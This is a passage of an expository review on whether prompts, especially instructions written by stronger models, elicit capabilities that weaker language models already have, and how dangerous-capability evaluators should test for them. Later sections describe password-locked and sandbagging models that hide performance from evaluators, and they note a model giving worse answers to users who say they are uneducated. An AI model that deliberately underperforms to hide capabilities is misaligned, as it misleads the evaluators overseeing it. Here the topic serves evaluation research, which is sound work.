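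The researchers illustrated the limit with very small transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After they retrained all its weights, it could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. When they instead kept the original weights fixed and searched for the best prefix, its accuracy at descending order was 0%.

They trained another small model on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each and adding 2 to each. Without a prefix, the model performed one of the tasks at random, but with the right prefix it performed the intended task with 90% to 98% accuracy. A larger model trained on the same four tasks could also combine two of them. With a prefix, it sorted the numbers and then added 1 to each with 93% accuracy, although it had never seen that combination.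 No prefix raised its accuracy above 1% on counting how often each number occurred, which required a new skill.

The researchers trained these prefixes, which were lists of numbers fed into the model at every layer. Ordinary text is a weaker kind of prefix, so the limit also applies to task-level instructions. But it rules out less than it seems to, for three reasons.

Petrov and colleagues' proof covers the question tokens within a single attention layer, but they also show that a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed it more, though the models still performed badly.

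The small transformers were also limited to one or a few tasks. A large language model has learned to follow written procedures in general, so a method it has never seen may combine skills it already has, such as sorting and then adding 1.

Finally, the proof may not cover text placed after the question. When Crispino and colleagues moved the instruction there, Llama-2-70b-chat's score on AddSub hardly changed. If the limit had been lowering the model's score, the move might have helped more.

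Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved limits on prompts made of ordinary text. If a prompt is much shorter than the answer, it hardly changes the probability the model gives the reference answer, averaged over its tokens, because the prompt's influence fades in the later parts of the answer. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. Prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers, so some long answers stay unlikely whatever short prompt the model gets. These theorems describe what happens as the lengths become extreme, and they require the exact wording of the reference answer, so they imply little about a 265-token instruction for a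 model that may word its solution in many ways.

### Instructions for the wrong task

If models use the meaning of an instruction, a misleading one should lower their accuracy. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with more than 30 prompt templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a good template, they asked the model whether we should assume that the second sentence is true. With a misleading one, they asked whether the first sentence was sports news. An irrelevant template included a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long.

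Models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with good ones, and often just as fast with misleading ones. But most of these models saw between 4 and 256 solved examples, and all except GPT-3 were fine-tuned on them, so they could learn the task without the instruction. Without examples, nearly all the models scored close to chance with every template. The exception was T0, a family of models trained to follow instructions. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with good ones. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, performed significantly differently with each type of template, but still did surprisingly well with the bad ones.

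Two years later, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested people as well as models on similar prompts. It used sentence pairs for which the misleading question and the original task had opposite answers, so each reply showed which task the person or model was doing. People followed the misleading instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5 often did the original task anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

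People also did the original task when given irrelevant text. On one such prompt, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. Apparently, seeing two sentences in a row suggests comparing them. A good score with irrelevant text therefore doesn't show that a model ignores instructions, since the question alone may reveal the task.

The old result thus holds mainly for weaker models, and the exception found for GPT-4 suggests that we shouldn't assume it holds for current ones. More recently, generated instructions that were accidentally wrong or incomplete have had mixed results. GPT-3.5 Turbo joined last letters almost perfectly under an instruction about fonts, but the question itself stated the task. The systematic review question doesn't state its task, and the model failed on it when the instruction left out the review's topic.

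### Models that reason without being asked

In the AgentInstruct experiments, the step-by-step phrase greatly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, though part of the gain came from how the program marked the answers. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The average score was 86.5% with the plain prompt and 86.3% with the phrase, and the changes for individual models ranged from −2.1 to 1.6 points. These models probably write out their steps on a mathematics problem even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

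Khan and colleagues also told each model that it was an expert, such as a mathematician. This raised the average on the same problems only to 87.1%, even though they chose some models' roles by trying all eight. Their largest reported gain, 44 points, came from Gemma 3 12B on the algebra questions in AQuA, where it scored 20.9% with the plain prompt, 23.2% with the phrase and 67.3% with a role. The first two scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet the same model solved about 86% of the GSM8K problems, so these scores probably reflect a problem with reading its answers.

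Solved examples also help less than they once did. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. When answers were marked correctly, the prompt without examples usually did as well as prompts with them, or better. Eight examples had at first seemed to help on GSM8K, but the marking program was taking the last number in each reply and often missed the boxed answer. Examples still improved the reasoning of weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

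The researchers tried examples with solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, but these rarely gave higher accuracy than using no examples. When they shuffled all the words in the examples or replaced them with "XXX", accuracy hardly fell in most settings. They concluded that strong models largely ignore examples.

Their own error counts suggest otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K with no examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. The examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, which left the average almost unchanged.

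None of these models had special training to reason at length. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on models that did. OpenAI's o3 mini gained less than a point on average from its own instructions on two collections of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing from optimized chess prompts. But gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, gained 17 points on puzzles with prompts from a small model trained to write them, and curated skills helped every agent in SkillsBench.

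The pattern makes sense if some of the reasons instructions help weaken faster than others as models improve. Asking for more reasoning adds little when a model already reasons, and describing common procedures probably adds little too, because training now covers them. A stronger model still has no access to an unstated rule or a fact missing from its training, so instructions that supply these should remain useful.

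### An experiment that separates the causes

A researcher could tell the explanations apart by giving one target model several prompts for the same questions. Every prompt would state the task, list the permitted answers and ask for reasoning, and the marking program would accept any clear statement of the right answer. Differences in accuracy would then not be due to answer format or a missing task statement. The models that write the instructions would see only practice questions that are not in the test.

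Before scoring, the researcher checks for leaked answers by searching each instruction for test questions and for facts that reveal their answers. On multiple-choice tasks, the researcher can also remove the question and have the weaker model answer from the instruction and the options. A score well above what the model gets from the options alone would suggest a leak.

Suppose the stronger model's instruction for a task contains facts that directly answer 30 of 1,030 test questions. The weaker model gets 612 questions right without the instruction and 730 with it, a gain of 11.5 percentage points. Of the 30 leaked questions, it gets 12 right without the instruction and all 30 with it. Excluding these questions, its score rises from 600 to 700 out of 1,000, a gain of 10.0 points.

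All of these numbers are invented, as are the percentages in the next table.

| Prompt for the target model | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Baseline with irrelevant text of equal length | 59 | 60 |
| Baseline with a request for longer reasoning | 63 | 60 |
| Instruction by the target itself | 68 | 60 |
| Stronger model's instruction, steps shuffled | 64 | 69 |
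| Stronger model's instruction | 70 | 70 |

The stronger model's instruction raises the weaker model's accuracy by 10 points on both tasks, but for different reasons. On task A, shuffling the steps removes six of the 10 points, so their order matters. The weaker model's own instruction adds eight points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on information only the stronger model could supply. On task B, shuffling the steps has little effect and the weaker model's own instruction doesn't help, so the stronger model's instruction most likely contains a fact or method that the weaker model lacks.

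The request for longer reasoning adds three points on task A. This is a fair test of computation only if the target writes about as many tokens as it does with the full instruction, so the researcher has to record the lengths. The effects needn't add up to 10 points, because they overlap. For example, good steps may work partly by making the reasoning longer.

The shuffled-steps control can make order look less important than it is, because a capable target model may put the steps back in order. Irrelevant text may distract the target and lower its score, so measuring the gain from that score would exaggerate the benefit of instructions. Using several irrelevant passages and measuring every gain from the baseline is safer.

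Since all the prompts share the same questions, the researcher can compare them question by question. If one prompt corrects b answers and spoils c others out of n, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that on task A the full instruction corrects 100 answers that the target got wrong with the shuffled steps, but leads it to get 40 others wrong that it had got right. The difference is 6.0 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is hard to attribute to chance. The two-point difference between the stronger model's instruction and the target's own might have a similar standard error, in which case it could easily be due to chance. The formula also ignores variation among instructions by the same writer, so each writer should produce several.

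The recognition explanation needs another test because the baseline already names the task. The researcher could invent a variant that can't have been in the target's training data, such as a shift cipher with the alphabet in a new order, and state the new order in every prompt. If the instruction helps with the normal alphabet but not with the new one, it probably works by triggering a method the target learned in training. If it helps equally with both, the target is applying the written steps to the new variant.

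## What a gain shows about hidden capability

If a stronger model's instruction raises a weaker model's accuracy, the instruction may have elicited a capability the weaker model already had, or it may have supplied the capability. To tell which happened, we need to know what the instruction contains and what it means for a model to have a capability.

### Three measures of the same model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define three terms informally in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs for a task. It possesses a capability if it exhibits that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. In their example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator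 is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from developers or auditors if they don't know a prompt that brings it out.

Let A(p) again be the target model's accuracy under prompt p. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- **Performance under one prompt** is A(p) for the prompt that the researchers happened to use.
- **Capability under the best available prompt** is the highest A(p) over all reasonable prompts.
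- **Capability after training** is the highest accuracy the model can reach when researchers may also change its weights, using a limited amount of data.

Each quantity is at least as large as the one before it, because the best prompt may be the one already in use and the best training may be none. The limit on data matters because a model can learn many new tasks from enough examples. Researchers never observe the best prompt directly, so they know only the best score so far, which is a lower bound on the best prompt's score.

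### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a hidden capability goes like this:

1. The target model's accuracy rose when the instruction was in its prompt.
2. The target's weights did not change.
3. The instruction supplied neither the answers nor a method that the target lacked.
4. So the target already had the capability.

The first premise holds only if the rise is too large to be due to chance or lucky guesses. The second is true of every prompting experiment. It rules out training as the source of the gain, but not the prompt, since large models can learn new rules from a prompt, not only recognize familiar tasks. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

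That premise is safest when the target wrote the instruction itself without seeing any answers, as in the main Strategy-Induct experiment. With its own instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly doubled its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers. Everything in that instruction came from the model, apart from three example questions and some generic requests. This is good evidence that the model could do more than its accuracy with the plain step-by-step prompt showed.

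The premise is harder to check when a stronger model writes the instructions. On the BBH-Induct tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gained more than twice as much from GPT-4o's instructions as from its own. The argument applies fairly well to the part of the gain that Llama's own instructions also produced. The rest could have come from GPT-4o better describing methods Llama already had, or from it supplying methods Llama lacked.

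### Labels, reminders, answers and recipes

The third premise holds for some kinds of text and fails for others.

**A list of allowed labels** supplies neither answers nor a method. It does make guessing pay, however. Suppose a model can work out a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest evenly among m labels. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/m

which gives k = (score − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m). With two labels, a score of 94.2%, which Vicuna-13b reached on film reviews, implies that k is about 88%. The same model's 52.4% on Coin Flip implies a k of about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero with 500 questions. Only the part of a gain that exceeds guessing is evidence of a capability.

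**A general reminder to check one's work** also satisfies the premise, because the same sentence could go into every prompt and so contains no information about the task. If accuracy rises, the model could evidently find and correct some of its own mistakes. Similarly, guidelines for evaluators from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, class a failure as "spurious" when an agent submits an answer without checking it and has plenty of its token budget left. "Spurious" means that the failure doesn't reflect the model's underlying capability. More specific reminders are closer to a method. The adapted spreadsheet skill, for example, required the model to reopen the saved file and read particular cells.

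A gain from **a table of answers** clearly doesn't show hidden capability. A long prompt could list the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model that can't multiply could then score close to 100% by looking up each answer. Testing it on three-digit numbers would show that it can't multiply. Real instructions rarely contain such a table, but the optimized prompt that listed the answer letter for each shape came close.

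A recipe for long multiplication is the hard case because it could either teach the model the method or remind the model to use it. To find 47 × 36 with the recipe, the model multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 30 to get 1,410, and adds the results to get 1,692. This method appears many times in most language models' training data, so the recipe may only be a reminder. An evaluator can check by asking the model to explain long multiplication without the recipe. If it gives the right steps, it already knew the method.

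If the model can't produce the steps but can follow them, the instruction has taught it the method. The model contributed the small multiplications, the addition and the ability to follow a procedure. That ability shouldn't count as already having the method, because any calculation that a computer can do can be written as a procedure. If it did count, a model that followed instructions perfectly would already have nearly every capability, and calling a capability "hidden" would mean very little.

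Facts raise the same difficulty as methods. In the SkillsBench task about flood risk, the skill named the right statistical distribution. Some agents may already have known that the US Geological Survey uses it, but not thought to apply it. Asking them directly would show whether the skill taught them this fact or reminded them of it. METR's stricter guidelines count the lack of a hint specific to one task as a "real" limitation, and the lack of generally useful advice as a spurious one.

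### How far standard prompts understate benchmark scores

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between one fixed prompt and better ones. They reran six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, which normally gives every model the same prompt, and tried several alternatives. HELM's prompt was zero-shot and did not ask for reasoning. One alternative used the same instruction in a different layout, and another added a request to reason step by step. Two optimizers, MIPROv2 and the random search over solved examples that also appeared in the chess study, used labelled training questions to search for better prompts.

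The table gives average scores over the seven benchmarks. The last column is the better of the two optimizers for each model.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Step by step | Better optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

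With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by about six points on average, and the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning. The average over all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the optimizers. Asking a model to reason gives it neither answers nor a task-specific method, so these gains are good evidence that the scores with HELM's prompt understated what the models could do.

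The fixed prompt also distorted comparisons between models. On calculations from patients' medical notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o3 Mini 34.0%. But o3 Mini reasons at length even when it isn't prompted to. When both models were prompted to reason, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%, so differences in medical or arithmetic ability probably explain little of the original 13-point gap.

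A prompt optimizer can raise accuracy further than asking the model to reason does. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, GPT-4o scored 62.2% with HELM's prompt, 67.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 73.2% with a prompt revised by the optimizer GEPA. GEPA used labelled questions to revise the prompt, so the prompt may contain knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. An evaluator would have to read it before crediting GPT-4o with the whole gain.

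Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that standard prompts hide large models' superiority on some questions. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small models and four large ones then answered these 115 questions again with instructions to be brief. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim argues that large models make mistakes on these questions because they write too much.

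Some of the gain may simply come from answers that the marking program could not read before. On multiple-choice questions, the program looked for a letter, but the standard prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The brief prompt also identified the question as multiple choice and asked for a letter with one sentence of explanation. The benchmark results fit this explanation fairly well. The small models' lead shrank sharply or reversed on the multiple-choice sets but hardly changed on BoolQ (23.5 points before and 24.3 after), where the standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No".

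The grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K are better evidence for the effect of brevity, because the brief prompt added no new answer format. With that prompt, the small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7, but this result comes from only 13 questions.

Choosing the questions by their results also exaggerates the effect, because large models had done unusually badly on all 115 questions with the standard prompts. Some of those failures probably depended on the exact wording, so almost any new prompt would have improved the score. A reworded prompt with no length limit would have been a useful control. Separately, Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound because the large models in this test were especially prone to long answers.

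A gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the questions would raise the overall score by about two points if accuracy on the rest stayed the same. But short prompts might lower accuracy on some of the rest, and Hakim tried them only on the 115 questions in that 7.7%.

Even if format explains much of the gain, the large models may still have had the ability Hakim credits them with. Under the standard prompt, a model could work out the right option but not write its letter, so the marking program would miss a capability the model had. The format explanation counts against the claim that long answers caused the errors. It also means lucky guesses may account for a small part of the gain, since a model that always names a letter will sometimes be right by accident.

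### What a failed instruction shows

A single prompt that works is enough to show that a capability exists, as long as the prompt doesn't give away the answers or the method. But a prompt that fails doesn't rule out the capability, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, another prompt that is hard to find might still work.

In the HELM experiment, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro with MIPROv2's prompt, 12 points below its score with a simple request to reason. The optimizer had only 70 labelled questions for this benchmark. A researcher who tried only that prompt would have underestimated the model. An instruction can also fail because it leaves out part of the question, as GPT-4's did for the systematic review, or because it has more steps than the target model can track.

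Models may also do worse for reasons an evaluator would not think to check. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

Repeated failures are some evidence that a model lacks a capability, especially if the evaluator tried very different prompts and the same prompts worked on similar models. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and they try the ones that occur to them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or to fail to draw out everything a model can do.

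### Models with a known hidden capability

A failed attempt to elicit a capability from an ordinary model is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the model can really do. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, whose true capability they did know. These models perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The password contains no answers or method, so the third premise is true by design.

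To make one, the researchers start with a strong model and a weak model. For programming problems, these were a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Pythia-1B. They first train the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that it makes a serious attempt at each problem even though it usually fails. Then they train the strong model on two sets of examples:

- problems without the password, paired with the weak model's answers
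- problems with the password before and after the text, paired with good answers

They also locked models on mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and explanations of errors in code. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning the locked models, which means training them a little further.

When the task required a long answer, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. A model can't learn to program from one solution, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter contains much less information than a full solution.

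Training on examples from one branch of mathematics usually restored performance on the others, often even when each branch had been locked with a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models given solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than it did but often stayed far below their true ability, however many solutions they saw. This weakens one of Anthropic's early safety tests, in which the company tried to elicit Claude 3's most dangerous capabilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude model. A low score after such training could still understate what the model can do.

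The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell whether an answer is right. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each round and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so weak in the subject that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. Like a prompt search guided by scores, reinforcement learning cannot improve on attempts that nearly always fail.

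*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared methods of bringing out such hidden capabilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the 2025 paper found that prompting and fine-tuning could both work, and it recommended fine-tuning. It also found that activation steering, which changes the numbers passed between a model's layers as the model runs, failed. In the 2026 paper, a more precise version of steering matched fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models but recovered nothing from models locked by a technique called circuit-breaking.

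*Activation Flow* (2026) gives an idea of how much capability can be hidden. It used two methods, training and prompting, to make each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters underperform. On easy four-option science questions, these locked models averaged 5%, compared with 92% for the unlocked ones. Fine-tuning raised their average to 88%. Guessing would score about 25%, so unless the replies were often unreadable, the locked models must have identified many of the right answers and avoided them.

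Fine-tuning seems to be the more reliable method, but it measures capability after training. It can reveal abilities that no prompt would reach, and with enough data it can create new ones. A successful fine-tuning run shows how much room for improvement there may be, but not that any prompt can achieve that improvement with the weights unchanged.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behavior into their models just before hiding it, so it may be easier to recover than a capability that stays hidden for other reasons. When they tested this with tiny models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They also did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, so they consider the models a poor test of prompting methods.

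According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), success on a model that is trivial to unlock shows only that the lock was weak. But a lock that is too aggressive may destroy the capability, leaving nothing to elicit.

### Measuring distance with soft prompts

A capability that takes one word of prompting to elicit is less hidden than one that takes a page. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) measures this difference using soft prompts. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. An ordinary prompt can use only the lists that correspond to real tokens, but the lists in a soft prompt can take any values. A program adjusts these values step by step until the model does as well as possible at the task, without changing the model's weights.

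Let L(n) be the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the desired output, after training a soft prompt of n tokens. If T is the highest acceptable loss, the distance to the behavior is

C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

For tasks with no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the length beyond which extra tokens hardly lower the loss. The table shows results for a very small model with 70 million parameters.

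| Soft prompt tokens | Repeating a one-token text | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 256 | not tested | 1.01 |
| 512 | not tested | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | not tested | 0.995 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the distance to repetition is at most four tokens. The loss on chess kept falling until about 512 tokens. Even then the model played badly, and a larger model with 160 million parameters struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that these models had no real hidden ability at chess, and that the long prompts mostly improved surface features such as how moves are written.

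The third premise also applies to soft prompts. Nordby trained the chess prompts on about 28 million tokens of recorded games, and hundreds of adjustable tokens can store a good deal of information from that data. A short soft prompt that works is therefore strong evidence that the model already had the capability, while a long one may have supplied part of it. Length is not a reliable guide for written instructions, because a page of generic advice may supply nothing and one short sentence can contain a crucial fact.

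Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights, so developers can do it but most outside users can't. The method is also unproven on capable models, since the largest model Nordby tested had 1.1 billion parameters. Limited computing power cut most of the training short, which may be why soft prompts of 64 tokens sometimes did worse than those of 16 on a grid pathfinding task. A poor result from a soft prompt, like one from a written instruction, can mean that the search for a good prompt failed.

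### When risk depends on the model and the instruction together

Someone worried about misuse may not care whether the third premise holds. If a good instruction lets a weak model help break into a computer network, and criminals can get that instruction, the danger is the same whether the method came from the model or the instruction. METR gives a similar reason for testing models with active help. When a model is widely available, many users will try different ways of getting more out of it, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting could achieve.

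*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, also notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Written instructions probably make skill less important, because once one person has a good instruction, others can copy it.

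Anyone who can get instructions from a stronger model can often have that model do the harmful task directly, in which case the weaker model adds little risk. But the stronger model may refuse the task and still write a general procedure that looks harmless. Its owner may also monitor how people use it, while a weaker model with public weights can run on a private computer.

Developers can't withdraw a model's weights once they are public, so a model that was safe at release may become more useful to criminals later, when stronger models can write better instructions for it. AISI lists new elicitation methods among the developments that can justify testing a model again.

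Whether a capability comes from the model or the instruction matters more when the concern is what the model might do without a user's help. An agent acting alone has only the methods it knows, can work out or can look up, so an instruction that taught it a new method would make it look more dangerous than it is. The agent might still find the same method in a public skill library, so the danger also depends on whether it has internet access.

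### What current guidance asks of evaluators

METR's guidelines, from March 2024, have evaluators improve a model on a set of development tasks and then run it on separate test tasks. They should give it good tools, at least basic fine-tuning and the chance to reason before acting. They then read the failed attempts and sort the failures into three types:

- **Spurious failures** include badly formatted answers, refusals, software bugs and faulty marking. Evaluators should fix these even on the test tasks, or count the attempt as a success.
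- **Real failures** include wrong reasoning about a difficult concept and missing knowledge. Evaluators should try to fix these on the development tasks, but leave them alone on the test tasks.
- **Tradeoffs** are failures with a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the token budget runs out. Evaluators may treat them either way, provided that they make a reasonable attempt at a fix on the development tasks.

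Under these rules, many of the gains from instructions, including a large part of AgentInstruct's gain over the plain prompt, would count as correcting spurious failures. The rules would not allow a hint that helps with only one test task. They are less clear about a stronger model that automatically writes an instruction for each new task. Each instruction would be specific to its task, but the model that writes it could count as part of the agent's general equipment, like a web browser.

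METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses, and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it issued them. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators using the guidelines can overestimate a model by mistaking a real limitation for a spurious one, or underestimate it by missing an easy fix.

AISI's protocol focuses more on experimental design than on kinds of failure. AISI recommends that researchers choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the development process, report negative results, and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. In 2026, AISI added that limits on computing power can also hide capabilities, since raising the limits for agents changed their measured ability.

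Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to use "state-of-the-art elicitation methods" when they test their models. These methods have to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects people to use it. The code's examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and extra computation at test time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation requirement with what eight AI companies report. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024, before the code existed, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations.

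NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026 (AISI, 2026). Much of the guide also applies to agents, but for details such as how to design the software around an agent, the network recommends other documents, including METR's 2024 example protocol (NAAIMES, 2026).

Neither METR's advice on elicitation nor AISI's summary of its protocol mentions instructions written by a stronger model. The EU code's examples don't either, though one of them, "prompt engineering", is broad enough to include such instructions. The code's requirement to match the abilities of likely misusers arguably covers them too, because anyone with access to a leading model can ask it to write them.

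METR also wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. AgentInstruct showed that having a stronger model write an instruction is cheap and easy, so evaluators who haven't tried it have little basis for that declaration.
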